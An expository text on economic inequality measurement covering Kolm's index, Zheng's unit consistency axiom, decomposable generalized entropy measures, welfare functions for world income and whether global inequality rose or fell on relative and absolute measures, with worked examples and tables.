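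Kolm's absolute index, K, seems to fail the test. Let P = (10, 25, 25) and Q = (11, 20, 29), in dollars a day. Both have a mean of 20 dollars, so growth doesn't affect the comparison.

| Unit | k | K for P | K for Q | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.01 | 0.254 dollars | 0.270 dollars | Q |
| Cents, k unchanged | 0.01 | 890 cents | 790 cents | P |
| Cents, k divided by 100 | 0.0001 | 25.4 cents | 27.0 cents | Q |

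When k is small, K depends mainly on the variance, which is 50 in P and 54 in Q. When k is large, it depends mainly on how far the poorest person's income is below the mean, which is 10 dollars in P and 9 in Q. The ranking of P and Q reverses at a k of about 0.049 per dollar. If k is 0.01 per dollar, switching to cents without adjusting it has the same effect as raising it to 1 per dollar, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking.

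The remedy is in the last row. Kolm rejected the view that scale invariance is only a rule about units, and his index doesn't need such a rule, because k is a rate per unit of money. If the social marginal value of income falls by 1 percent with each extra dollar, it falls by about 0.01 percent with each extra cent. Anyone who converts the incomes therefore has to convert k too:

K(λx; k/λ) = λ · K(x; k)

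A judge who converts incomes from dollars to cents but leaves k at 0.01 becomes a hundred times more averse to inequality, which explains why the ranking changes. A poverty line also has to be adjusted when the unit changes, so a line of 2 dollars becomes 200 cents.

### Zheng's weaker requirement

The economist Buhong Zheng proposed a way to keep what is right in the argument from units, in *Unit-Consistent Decomposable Inequality Measures* (2007). His axiom, unit consistency, applies only to rankings:

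if I(x) < I(y), then I(λx) < I(λy), for every λ > 0.

Subramanian thinks the usual requirement, that an index's value not change with the currency, may be stronger than necessary. The standard deviation and the absolute Gini both violate it but satisfy Zheng's axiom. So requiring rankings to stay the same when the currency changes, with every parameter held fixed, is not yet a reason to prefer a relative index.

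The axiom excludes some of the intermediate measures. Del Río and Alonso-Villar (2008), in *Rankings of income distributions*, show that Bossert and Pfingsten's index is not unit consistent. Adding 20 dollars to every income before computing the Gini coefficient shows why. The result is 0.125 for A = (10, 30) and 0.15 for (22, 58). If the incomes are converted to cents but the constant stays at 20, the results are 0.248 and 0.224, so A becomes the more unequal distribution.

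Converting the constant along with the incomes would again solve the problem. Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo's method does this automatically, because its neutral changes depend on a starting distribution, which is in the same currency as everything else. The indices that del Rio Otero and Alonso-Villar introduced in 2007 combine this approach with unit consistency.

### Inequality within and between groups

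Zheng combined his axiom with decomposability, a property that economists use to study regions, age groups or countries. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, calls an index decomposable if total inequality is a weighted average of the inequality within groups, plus the inequality between groups. The inequality between groups is what would remain if everyone had their group's mean income.

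Suppose a country has two regions, one with the incomes in A and the other with those in B = (20, 60). The variance is 100 in the first region and 400 in the second, an average of 250. If everyone had their region's mean income, the incomes would be (20, 20, 40, 40), with a variance of 100. The variance of all four actual incomes is 350, the sum of 250 and 100.

The Gini coefficient does not decompose in this way, as P and Q show. Suppose three people have the incomes in P and seven others have 20 dollars each. If the three people's incomes change to those in Q, the Gini coefficient within their group rises from 0.167 to 0.2. Nothing changes in the other group, and both groups still have a mean of 20 dollars. Yet the Gini coefficient for all ten people falls from 0.085 to 0.081, because the gaps between members of different groups shrink by more in total than the gaps within the first group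 grow. The absolute Gini for all ten people also falls.

Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived all the indices that do decompose. As Fine presents the result, they have the form

I(x) = (1 / θ(μ, n)) · Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f(μ)]

where f is strictly convex, meaning that its slope rises with income, and θ is a positive function of the mean and the number of people. The weight on group j is θ(μⱼ, nⱼ)/θ(μ, n). Nothing in this form requires scale invariance. Adding that requirement leaves a family with one parameter, α, known as the generalized entropy family:

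GE = (1 / α(α − 1)) · (1/n) Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1], when α is neither 0 nor 1

GE = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ), when α = 0

GE = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) · ln(xᵢ/μ), when α = 1

The second formula is the mean log deviation and the third is the Theil index. The economist Henri Theil took both from information theory. With α = 2, the index is half the square of the coefficient of variation. A lower α makes the index more sensitive to gaps among the poor. In the country with two regions, the mean log deviation is 0.144 within each region and 0.059 between them, for a total of 0.203.

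For α below 1, a generalized entropy index ranks distributions with the same number of people in the same order as Atkinson's index with an inequality aversion of 1 − α. For α of 1 or more, it has no counterpart among Atkinson's indices. Fine covers these values by adding a term for total income to the additive welfare function.

The weights in what Bourguignon calls a "weighted average" do not always sum to one. *Multilevel Decomposition of Generalized Entropy Measures Using Constrained Bayes Estimation* (2025), which applies the family to Japanese regions, points out that they are certain to do so only for the mean log deviation, which uses each group's share of the population, and the Theil index, which uses each group's share of income. With α = 2, the weights on the regions with incomes A and B are 0.22 and 0.89, which sum to 1.11. The part within regions therefore depends partly on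 how far apart the regional means are.

### The family that unit consistency allows

Replacing scale invariance with unit consistency in Shorrocks's general form gives a larger family. To derive it, start with distributions that have the same mean and the same number of people, which the index ranks by Σ f(xᵢ). If two people both have an income of x and a small amount h moves from one to the other, the sum rises by about f″(x) · h². The same change between two people with an income of y raises it by about f″(y) · h². The ratio of the two tells us how the index weighs a gap at one income against a gap at another, and a change of unit must not affect it:

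f″(x) / f″(y) = f″(λx) / f″(λy)

This is the equation that led to Atkinson's functions, with f″ in place of f′. So f″ must be a power of income, which we can write as x^(α−2). Integrating twice gives x^α / [α(α − 1)], or a logarithmic form when α is 0 or 1. Any linear terms cancel when we subtract f(μ).

That leaves θ. Changing the unit multiplies the index by λ^α · θ(μ, n)/θ(λμ, n). If this factor depended on the mean, two equally unequal distributions with different means would cease to be equally unequal once the unit changed. So θ must be a power of the mean too, μ^β. If we also require that merging identical copies of a population leaves inequality the same, the result is

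Z = (1 / α(α − 1)μ^β) · (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ^α − μ^α), when α is neither 0 nor 1

Z = (1/μ^β) · (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ), when α = 0

Z = (1/μ^β) · (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ · ln(xᵢ/μ), when α = 1

If a change of currency unit multiplies all incomes by λ, it multiplies Z by λ^(α−β). This factor is 1 when β = α, which gives the generalized entropy family. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* credits Zheng with the wider class but uses only relative measures.

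| α | β | Index | A = (10, 30) | B = (20, 60) | C = (20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Half the squared coefficient of variation | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 1 | Half of Krtscha's measure | 2.5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0 | Half the variance | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | Mean log deviation | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.059 |
| 0 | −1 | Mean log deviation times the mean | 2.88 | 5.75 | 1.77 |

Krtscha's measure, which he derived from a rule for sharing growth, thus also belongs to a family based on decomposition and a requirement about units. So do all measures that divide the variance by a power of the mean. In an earlier paper, *On Intermediate Measures of Inequality*, Zheng had found that the unit-consistent intermediate measures generalize an existing one, and that they don't stay intermediate under repeated neutral changes either.

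The variance is the only absolute index in the family. Adding the same amount to everyone's income must not change how an absolute index weighs a gap at one income against a gap at another, so f″ must be an exponential function or a constant. Only a constant is also a power of income, as the family requires, and it gives the variance. The exponential functions include those used in Kolm's index. Bosmans and Cowell (2009), in *The class of absolute decomposable inequality measures*, characterise the complete absolute class using only a weak form of decomposability and without assuming that the indices are differentiable.

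Some familiar indices are transformations of decomposable ones. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and K ranks distributions in the same order as e^(kK) − 1, which is decomposable. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that total inequality be computable from the size, mean and inequality of each group, and showed that every such index is a monotonic transformation of a decomposable one. The next table applies this looser standard and shows which indices are unit-consistent when all parameters are held fixed as the currency unit changes.

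| Index | Kind | Decomposable | Unit consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, standard deviation | Absolute | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute Gini | Absolute | No | Yes |
| Kolm's index K | Absolute | Yes | No |
| Krtscha's measure | Intermediate | Yes | Yes |
| Gini coefficient times the absolute Gini | Intermediate | No | Yes |
| Generalized entropy of income plus a constant | Intermediate | Yes | No |

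### What the second parameter changes

The weight on group j is its share of the population times (μⱼ/μ)^β. This equals the population share when β = 0 and the income share when β = 1, so the weights sum to one for the variance (β = 0) and for Krtscha's measure (β = 1). Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, calls a decomposition "classical" only if its weights are population shares or income shares. She represents the incomes of three people as a point in a triangle of income shares. Doubling every income in P leaves its point unchanged, so the triangle suits relative indices but cannot accommodate Krtscha's measure or the variance.

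The choice of β does not affect the percentage of inequality that lies between groups. The between-group and within-group parts are both divided by μ^β, which cancels in the ratio. In the country with two regions, the part between regions is 100 of 350 on the variance, 3.33 of 11.67 on Krtscha's measure and 0.056 of 0.194 on half the squared coefficient of variation, or 28.6 percent each time. Economists who disagree about whether growth raised inequality can therefore agree on what percentage of it comes from differences between regions at any one date, provided they use the same α. A different α can change the percentage, which is 29.0 on the mean log deviation, where α = 0.

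Unit consistency also leaves open whether an index should rise or fall with growth. The variance divided by the cube of the mean falls by half from A to B, as Dalton would have wanted. The variance multiplied by the mean rises from 2,000 in A to 3,000 in C, so even equal additions increase it, and poorer people must gain more than richer people in absolute terms to keep it from rising. Both indices belong to Zheng's family, so rejecting either one requires an argument other than unit consistency.

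### Later uses and a remaining value judgement

Other economists soon extended the axiom to related subjects. *Multidimensional unit- and subgroup-consistent inequality and poverty measures* (2008) applies it to several dimensions of well-being at once. *Unit Consistency and Bipolarization of Income Distributions* (2010), by Lasso de la Vega, Urrutia and Díez, applies it to measures of how far a population has split into a rich group and a poor one. *On the Measurement of Intermediate Inequality* (2014), by Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar, develops a unit-consistent Lorenz comparison for centrist views. Its curves approach the absolute Lorenz curve as the rule for sharing new income approaches equal division.

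*A Note on α‐Gini Measures* (Mussard and Mornet, 2019) characterises a generalisation of the Gini coefficient that has one sensitivity parameter, is unit consistent and is decomposable in a weaker sense. The gaps behind the Gini coefficient can always be divided into those within groups and those between groups. In the example with ten people, the change from P to Q raises the within-group total from 30 to 36 dollars and lowers the between-group total from 140 to 126, counting each pair once. This explains why the coefficient fell, but the between-group total depends on more than the groups' means.

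Scale invariance, translation invariance and the compromises between them all impose value judgements, as Lasso de la Vega and colleagues stress. Unit consistency is appealing partly because it imposes fewer, but it is not neutral. An index with fixed parameters gives the same value whether incomes are converted from dollars to cents or everyone becomes a hundred times richer in real terms. An axiom that prevents the conversion from reversing a ranking therefore also prevents such growth from reversing one.

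Suppose real incomes in P and Q grow a hundredfold, to (1,000, 2,500, 2,500) and (1,100, 2,000, 2,900) dollars a day. With k fixed at 0.01 per dollar of constant purchasing power, K ranks Q as more unequal before the growth and P as more unequal after it. The ranking reverses because the relative inequality aversion behind K rises with income, not because of any change in currency. As everyone grows richer, the judge gives more weight to the poorest person.

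One may well object to that, since the poorest person seems to need less attention at 1,000 dollars a day than at 10. This objection is ethical, and it would not apply to a function whose aversion to inequality falls as income rises, such as log(x − 5). This function also contains a sum of money, 5 dollars, and can reverse a ranking when all incomes grow. Its user can keep the currency from affecting the result by changing the 5 to 500 when incomes are in cents. Unit consistency is a useful safeguard against forgetting this conversion, particularly when researchers compare studies from several countries, but it is too strong a requirement for anyone who thinks that inequality among the poor should be judged differently from inequality among the rich.

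## 2010: valuing an extra dollar across the whole range of world incomes

A welfare function for the whole world has to compare the value of an extra dollar to a farm labourer in India with its value to a lawyer in New York. Atkinson's 1970 index does so by assuming that relative inequality aversion is the same at every income. In *On Analyzing the World Distribution of Income*, Atkinson and Brandolini (2010) proposed a more flexible function. Their working paper, *On analysing the world distribution of income* (2008), had given three reasons. Incomes differ so much across the world that economists can't simply carry over national methods. Economists also have to reconcile measures of world inequality with measures of world poverty. And a measure can be relative or absolute in more than one way.

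### How a constant rate compounds

An extra dollar for the poorest tenth of Indians in 1992 counts almost 20,000 times as much as an extra dollar for the richest tenth of Americans if inequality aversion is 2, and 1.85 times as much if it is 0.125. Both figures imply that the Americans had about 140 times the Indians' income.

A ratio of 140 is about seven doublings, and with an aversion of 2, each doubling of income divides the value of an extra dollar by four. A judge might find a factor of four reasonable between neighbours when one earns twice as much as the other, without foreseeing that about seven such steps multiply to a factor of almost 20,000.

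On the leaky bucket test, a judge with an aversion of 2 would take a dollar from the Americans even if only one two-hundredth of a cent reached the Indians. The result is similar for large transfers. If the American has 70,000 dollars a year and the Indian has 500, the judge would approve of taking 10,000 dollars from the American as long as 60 cents reached the Indian.

With an aversion of 0.125, 54 cents of each dollar must reach the recipient, which is easier to accept. But a dollar for the poorest Indians counts only 1.37 times as much as a dollar for a low-income German, who has about twelve times their income. Within a country, doubling someone's income lowers the value of an extra dollar by only 8 percent. Atkinson and Brandolini concluded that no single value suits transfers both within and between countries. The economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees, who wrote about appraising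 public projects in developing countries, had also objected to the assumption that the value of income falls at a constant rate.

Some of the difficulty would remain under any welfare function, because these weights multiply. With an aversion of 2, a dollar for the Indian counts about 154 times as much as a dollar for the German, which counts about 127 times as much as a dollar for the rich American. Anyone who accepts both weights has to accept their product, almost 20,000. Without constant aversion, a judge could make one weight large and the other small, but two large weights would still have a large product.

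An aversion of 1 gives 12 for the first step, 11 for the second and 140 overall. Some people may find all three figures acceptable, so the conclusion that no single level of aversion is acceptable is an ethical judgement.

### What surveys say about the rate

Surveys don't narrow the choice much. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that estimates of aversion to income inequality are typically between 0.1 and 0.5 when people are asked about taking money from a richer person and giving part of it to a poorer one. Estimates range from 1 to over 3 when people choose between a richer, more unequal society and a poorer, more equal one. If one person's income is 140 times another's, the lower range implies that an extra dollar for the poorer person counts 1.6 to 12 times as much as one for the richer person, while the upper range implies that it counts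 140 to over 2.7 million times as much.

People may also give low answers because the task confuses them. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how important it was to raise life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The answers implied an aversion to inequality of life satisfaction of 0.48 overall, 0.61 among respondents who found the questions completely clear, and about zero among those who said the questions made no sense at all.

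The size of the transfer matters too, as *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* explains. Suppose two people have 30 and 60 dollars a day. For a very small transfer from the richer to the poorer, a judge with an aversion of 2 accepts a loss of three quarters of the transfer, which many people would find excessive. But the same judge is indifferent between (30, 60) and (40, 40), where the richer person gives up 20 dollars and the poorer one receives 10. Someone who thinks equality is worth losing half the transfer therefore has an aversion of 2, even if they reject a loss of three quarters on a small transfer. Applying the formula for small transfers to survey answers about large ones will underestimate aversion.

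### Kolm's index concentrates the weight within rich countries

Under Kolm's absolute index, aversion to inequality rises in proportion to income. Atkinson and Brandolini showed that this doesn't solve the problem. The index can give the second-poorest tenth of Americans 90 times the weight of the richest tenth but barely change the comparison of India with Germany.

This is because Kolm's weights depend on the gap in dollars between incomes. The next table uses round annual incomes of 500 dollars for the Indian, 6,200 for the German and 70,000 for the richest Americans, which reproduce the weights quoted above. The figure for the second-poorest tenth of Americans, 8,000 dollars, is an assumption.

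| Welfare function | Indian over richest American | Indian over German | Second-poorest American tenth over richest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion of 2 | 19,600 | 154 | 77 |
| Aversion of 1 | 140 | 12 | 9 |
| Aversion of 0.125 | 1.85 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| Kolm's, k about 0.00007 per dollar | 155 | 1.5 | 90 |

The incomes of the Indian and the German differ by only 5,700 dollars, compared with 62,000 dollars for the two groups of Americans. Raising k to about 0.0004 would make a dollar count 12 times as much for the Indian as for the German, but it would also have the absurd effect of making a dollar count over 500 billion times as much for the second-poorest Americans as for the richest. The difference between hunger and a modest income in Germany is small in dollars, and no exponential function can give it much weight without giving overwhelming weight to the much larger gaps among the well-off.

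### Two ways of leaving the relative view

Kolm's index differs from Atkinson's in the shape of the welfare function, and also in stating the cost of inequality as an amount of money instead of a share of mean income. Atkinson and Brandolini wanted to keep these two choices apart. Either welfare function yields an equally distributed equivalent income, y_e, and with either one we can report μ − y_e or divide it by the mean, μ. For A = (10, 30), B = (20, 60) and C = (20, 40), in dollars a day, this gives four indices:

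| Welfare function | Cost of inequality | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson's, aversion of 2 | Share of the mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Atkinson's, aversion of 2 | Dollars | 5.00 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| Kolm's, k = 0.1 | Share of the mean | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Kolm's, k = 0.1 | Dollars | 4.34 | 13.25 | 4.34 |

The top row is relative, the bottom row is absolute, and the middle two are intermediate. An economist can therefore compromise between the relative and absolute views by mixing the two choices, without needing a rule for how people should share the gains from growth.

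Changing the welfare function affects policy because it changes which distributions are better and how large a leak is acceptable. Stating the cost in dollars changes neither, because y_e stays the same.

Over long periods, the trend in the cost of inequality can look very different depending on whether the cost is stated in dollars or as a share of income. Mean world income rose more than sevenfold between 1820 and 1992, the period to which Atkinson and Brandolini applied their measure. If inequality had cost the same share of income throughout, its cost in dollars would have risen by the same factor, whatever the welfare function.

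The effect of the welfare function's shape is less predictable. From A to B, Kolm's function with k = 0.1 raises the share by 53 percent, while stating the cost in dollars contributes a further factor of two. The share would rise almost in proportion to mean income if k were very small, but would hardly change if k were very large, because y_e would already be close to the lowest income. A report that the absolute cost of world inequality has risen sharply is hard to interpret unless it also gives the share, because much of the increase may come from multiplying by a larger mean.

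### Caring only about poverty

Some people don't object to inequality itself and care only whether anyone is poor. A common measure for them is the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people's incomes fall short of a poverty line. With a line of 20 dollars, the poverty gap is 10 dollars in A and zero in B and C. By this measure, an extra dollar counts fully for anyone below the line and not at all for anyone above it.

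Atkinson had come to this view of poverty by studying charity. In *Welfare Economics and Giving for Development* (2007), he observed that gifts for development are one of the few direct ways people reveal what they think about global redistribution. Donors seemed to him to care less about recipients' welfare than about raising their incomes to a standard such as a dollar a day, and might hardly consider, for instance, how many hours recipients had to work for it. He therefore put the recipient's poverty gap directly into the donor's objective. He also suggested that donors imagine helping one person or a few, since a gift spread over millions would make no visible difference to any of them.

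Gifts are nevertheless poor evidence about inequality aversion. Following the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, Atkinson assumed that a donor counts another person's welfare as a fraction of his own. With an aversion of 2, an American with 70,000 dollars should give an extra dollar to an Indian with 500 unless this fraction is below one in 19,600. If he keeps the dollar, he may care very little about strangers, have a lower aversion, or suspect that the charity will waste the money. A world welfare function leaves out the fraction and counts everyone equally, whereas a donor country's welfare function includes people abroad only to the extent that its citizens care about them.

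### A function with four parameters

Atkinson and Brandolini's measure combines poverty and inequality in one function with four parameters. The poverty gap and a form like Kolm's are limiting cases of it. A simple function, constructed here for illustration and different from their own formula, shows how four parameters can achieve this. Let the social marginal value of income be

f′(y) = a + (1 − a) · [1 + (y/z)^b]^(−q)

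where a is between 0 and 1 and the other parameters are positive. An extra dollar is worth almost 1 to someone with practically no income, and its value falls towards a as income rises.

- The floor, a, limits how much more the poor can count than the rich. If a is 0.01, nobody's dollar counts more than 100 times as much as anyone else's.
- The income z, in dollars, sets where the value of income begins to fall substantially.
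- The exponent b sets how abruptly it falls around z.
- The exponent q affects how fast it goes on falling above z.

The poverty gap corresponds to setting a to zero and letting b grow without limit. The value of a dollar then becomes 1 if y is below z, because (y/z)^b shrinks to zero, and zero if y is above z, because (y/z)^b grows without limit. Adding up the value of all the dollars a person has gives y or z, whichever is smaller. Total welfare is therefore nz minus the poverty gap, where n is the number of people, so maximising welfare is the same as minimising the poverty gap.

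Setting a to zero and b to 1 gives Kolm's function, (1 + y/z)^(−q). This is the marginal value behind Kolm's centrist index, where z is the constant added to incomes. It approaches e^(−ky) if z and q grow together with q/z fixed at k. If z instead shrinks towards zero while q stays fixed, it approaches Atkinson's function with an aversion of q.

Between these limits, the function can produce a pattern of weights that neither Kolm's nor Atkinson's can. With a = 0.01, z = 1,000 dollars a year, b = 2 and q = 1, a dollar for the Indian counts 23 times as much as a dollar for the German and 79 times as much as a dollar for the richest American. A dollar for the second-poorest Americans counts only 2.5 times as much as one for the richest. A judge with these parameters puts nearly all the weight on the step out of extreme poverty. Relative aversion is 0.4 at an income of 500 dollars, 1.4 at 6,200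 and 0.04 at 70,000, so proportional growth could either raise or lower measured inequality, depending on people's starting incomes.

The limiting case of the poverty gap is less useful for measuring inequality. With a poverty line of 20 dollars, nobody in B is poor, and any equal distribution that gives each person at least 20 dollars counts as just as good as B. The equally distributed equivalent income could therefore be 20 dollars or 40, which makes the cost of inequality half of all income or nothing. A function that ranks societies by poverty alone can't measure the cost of inequality above the line.

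The poverty gap may still be a good guide for spending a limited budget on the poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compared policies that minimise the poverty gap with policies that maximise the sum of the logarithms of income, which implies an inequality aversion of 1. When the budget was just enough to cut the poverty rate to 1 percent in each sample country, minimising the poverty gap produced only 1 percent less welfare than maximising the sum of logarithms. Both policies direct money to households that are probably very poor.

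The two aims differ in the size of some payments. In Togo, maximising welfare led to more large transfers, including some above 2.15 dollars a day, the poverty line itself. Nobody needs that much to reach the line, so such a payment can never be the best way to reduce the gap. The aims agree closely on this task, but they would disagree sharply if incomes doubled for everyone above the line, because that gain would not change the poverty gap.

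### Flexibility and its price

Four parameters give a judge much freedom but require decisions that few people are prepared to make. Even the single parameter of Atkinson's index may have discouraged its use. In *A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2023) searched documents of the large development banks and found "Atkinson index" in 122 of them and "average income" in 15,492. The comparison exaggerates the difference because average income has many other uses, but their suggestion that people avoid measures they find hard to explain is plausible.

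Their alternative is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a reference income z:

welfare gap = (1/n) Σᵢ z/yᵢ

With a reference income z of 20 dollars, the two factors in A are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. The factors in B are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67, so B is better because its average is lower. The same formula measures poverty if we count only people below z and subtract 1 from each factor, which makes poverty 0.5 in A and zero in B. To measure inequality, we replace z with the mean, and the result is 1.33 in both A and B. The inequality measure is therefore relative, and mean income and inequality together determine the welfare gap.

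Changing the parameter z rescales the welfare gap but does not affect which of two distributions ranks as better. The ranking is the same as under Atkinson's welfare function with an inequality aversion of 2. At that value, a dollar for the poorest Indians counts almost 20,000 times as much as one for the richest Americans. Kraay and colleagues defend this value as common in macroeconomic models and close to an estimated global average of 1.92. The World Bank has since adopted the measure as the "global prosperity gap", with a reference income of 25 dollars a day. In 2019 the gap was 5.0, so by this measure the world's incomes were as good as 5 dollars a day for everyone.

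In *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) required a simple measure to be an average of separate contributions from each person, to be expressed as an amount of income or a ratio of two incomes, and to contain at most one parameter in units of money. They proved that only measures based on the ordinary mean or the harmonic mean meet these requirements, and that only the harmonic mean also satisfies the transfer principle. An aversion of 2 thus follows from wanting a formula that is easy to explain. As they acknowledge, requirements of this kind have no ethical motivation, so the proof gives no reason to think that 2 is the right value.

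The drawback of this simplicity is greatest at very low incomes. A person with 50 cents a day contributes a factor of 50 to the global prosperity gap. An extra cent a day lowers that factor by 0.98, while no gain can lower the factor of someone on 25 dollars by more than 1. Since incomes near zero could dominate the average, Kraay and colleagues counted all incomes below 50 cents as 50 cents. The correction is sensible given how unreliable such figures are, but with it a gain from 20 to 40 cents does not change the measure.

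Other functions make aversion vary with income but need fewer than four parameters. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* proposes one with two, a minimum income c and a number γ:

f(y) = (ln(y/c))^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), for incomes above c and γ other than 1

The function's relative aversion is 1 + γ/ln(y/c), which is very high just above the minimum and falls towards 1 as income rises. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to the share of income a person can be required to give up for someone else's gain, and the limit is lower for people with low incomes. If γ is 2 and the minimum is 5 dollars a day, a person with 20 dollars never has to give up more than half, while a person with 2,000 dollars may have to give up 95 percent. This fits the view that the poor deserve more protection. But because aversion never falls below 1, an extra dollar for the poorest Indians must count at least 140 times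 as much as one for the richest Americans. The function is also undefined for anyone at or below the minimum.

Choosing a reference income also raises the same problems as choosing a poverty line. With four parameters, very different combinations can produce nearly the same weights at a few chosen incomes but different weights elsewhere. It would help readers if researchers published the weights, such as 23 for the Indian over the German and 79 for the Indian over the richest American. Most people have no opinion about whether q should be 1 or 2, but they can say whether an extra dollar for the Indian should count 23 times as much as one for the German.

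## From 2003: has world inequality risen or fallen?

Suppose average income is 10,000 dollars a year in one country and 1,000 in another, and that it grows at 2 percent a year in the richer country and 5 percent in the poorer. The ratio of the two incomes falls every year until they are equal, after about 80 years. But the gap in dollars widens for 48 years, from 9,000 to about 15,500, before it starts to narrow. During those 48 years, two economists with the same figures could disagree about whether the countries were becoming more or less equal.

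In the first year the richer country gains 200 dollars per person and the poorer one only 50. The gap keeps widening until the ratio of their incomes falls to the ratio of their growth rates, here 5 to 2, when the poorer country has two fifths of the richer one's income.

Ravallion made a similar calculation for two groups in the world distribution. From 1988 to 2008, the incomes of people just above the middle grew by 3.6 percent a year. The incomes of people between the 80th and 90th percentiles, roughly the rich world's middle class, grew by only 0.23 percent a year. In 2008 the richer group's incomes were 5.7 times as high. If both rates continued, the absolute gap would start shrinking at once and close after 53 years. If the richer group's incomes grew by 1 percent a year instead, the gap would widen for about 20 years and take about 70 to close.

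Much of the public disagreement about world inequality is of this kind. Zito Guerriero (2024), in *A more equal world?*, notes that Branko Milanovic calls the years from 2000 to 2020 an age of convergence, Lucas Chancel and Thomas Piketty think inequality stayed constant, and the anthropologist Jason Hickel thinks it rose. Yet standard relative measures fell in all the datasets researchers use.

### Percentages and dollars

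In 2003 Ravallion objected to using only relative measures in the debate on globalisation. He later compared relative and absolute measures using household surveys that Christoph Lakner and Milanovic had compiled for 1988 to 2008. The world's Gini coefficient fell from 0.72 to 0.71. The absolute Gini, which he scaled to start at the same value, rose to 0.90.

The "elephant curve", drawn from Lakner and Milanovic's data, plots the percentage growth of income at each point of the world distribution. Growth was high around the middle (the elephant's head), low among the rich world's middle class, and high again for the richest 1 percent (the raised trunk). When Ravallion plotted the gains in dollars, the head almost disappeared. Over the 20 years, the poorest 5 percent gained 7 cents a day per person and the richest 1 percent gained almost 70 dollars.

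Miguel Niño-Zarazúa, Laurence Roope and Finn Tarp covered a longer period in *Global Inequality*. They used the World Income Inequality Database, a collection of national statistics maintained by a United Nations University research institute. For each country, they estimated the incomes of 1,000 representative people from published income shares and multiplied these by GDP per person at constant prices and purchasing power. They then merged the countries into one world distribution. The intermediate Gini in the table is the Gini coefficient times the absolute Gini.

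| Measure | Kind | 1975 | 2005 | 2010 | Change, 1975–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Relative | 0.739 | 0.680 | 0.631 | −15% |
| Coefficient of variation | Relative | 1.899 | 1.889 | 1.650 | −13% |
| Intermediate Gini | Intermediate | 2,931 | 4,157 | 4,232 | +44% |
| Krtscha's measure | Intermediate | 19,342 | 32,036 | 28,902 | +49% |
| Absolute Gini | Absolute | 3,964 | 6,108 | 6,703 | +69% |
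| Standard deviation | Absolute | 10,184 | 16,958 | 17,518 | +72% |

Errors in the data are unlikely to explain the fall in relative inequality. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues recalculated the Gini coefficient on the extreme assumption that India and China had been as equal as Hungary in 1975 and as unequal as South Africa in 2010. The coefficient still fell, from 0.735 to 0.691. The fall in relative inequality came entirely from smaller differences between countries. Measured by the mean log deviation, inequality between countries fell from 1.087 to 0.507, while inequality within them rose from 0.262 to 0.297.

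### Where the answer changes

Since even the intermediate measures rose, how close to the relative view does a person have to be to conclude that world inequality fell? Bosmans and colleagues studied this question for 115 countries from 1980 to 2009. They assigned everyone their country's average income, which leaves out inequality within countries.

To compare two years, they first raised incomes in the poorer year until the means were equal. They shared a fraction α of the extra income in proportion to people's incomes and the rest equally, with α equal to 0 on the absolute view and 1 on the relative view. They then compared the Lorenz curves. If the curves do not cross, every measure that satisfies the transfer principle and treats this way of sharing growth as neutral ranks the two years' inequality in the same order.

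The 30 years make 435 pairs. In 213 of them, the later year was more unequal by every absolute measure, and this result usually extends to values of α a little below one half (to 0.46 for 1980 and 2005, for example). No pair shows both a rise in mean income and a fall in inequality by every measure, even if only purely relative measures are counted. The familiar result that relative inequality between countries has fallen therefore depends on the relative measure used.

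The result for the whole period, 1980 to 2009, is weaker. World income fell in the recession of 2009, and almost every measure, from the absolute to the nearly relative, shows less inequality that year than in 2008. As a result, even some absolute measures do not show more inequality in 2009 than in 1980. Bosmans and colleagues therefore looked at two families of measures separately. Generalised versions of the Gini coefficient all show a rise from 1980 to 2009 for α up to 0.53, and generalised entropy measures all do for α up to 0.49. Some members of both families show a rise even when α is 1, because they give great weight to the poorest countries.

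The figures for 1975 and 2010 imply a similar threshold for inequality between people rather than countries. Mean income rose by 98 percent and the absolute Gini by 69 percent. If people had shared 70 percent of the growth in proportion to their 1975 incomes and the rest equally, the absolute Gini would also have risen by 69 percent. Someone who judges by the Gini should conclude that inequality fell only if their α is above about 0.70, so a person halfway between the relative and absolute views should conclude that it rose.

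### The record from 1950 to 2026

*Trends in global inequality using a new integrated dataset* (Gradín, 2021) extended the record to every year from 1950 to 2019, for 209 countries and territories. Absolute inequality rose almost continuously, within and between countries, and fell only around the main world recessions. The absolute Lorenz curves do not cross in most comparisons, so the conclusion does not depend on which absolute index is used.

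The year relative inequality began to fall depends on the index. The mean log deviation, which is sensitive to the gains of the poorer 40 percent of the world, began to fall in 1976. The Gini coefficient began to fall in 1991, and the coefficient of variation, which responds more to rising incomes at the top, in 1998. An index that gives extreme weight to the very poorest began to rise again after 2005. Ravallion found a similar pattern with Atkinson's index for 1988 to 2008, which fell with inequality aversion of up to 4 and rose with aversion of 5.

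The earliest figures are the least certain. Around 1950, only about half the world's people lived in countries with an income survey within five years of that date, and Gradín filled many gaps by holding a country's income shares constant. The trend for those years therefore mostly reflects differences in average income between countries.

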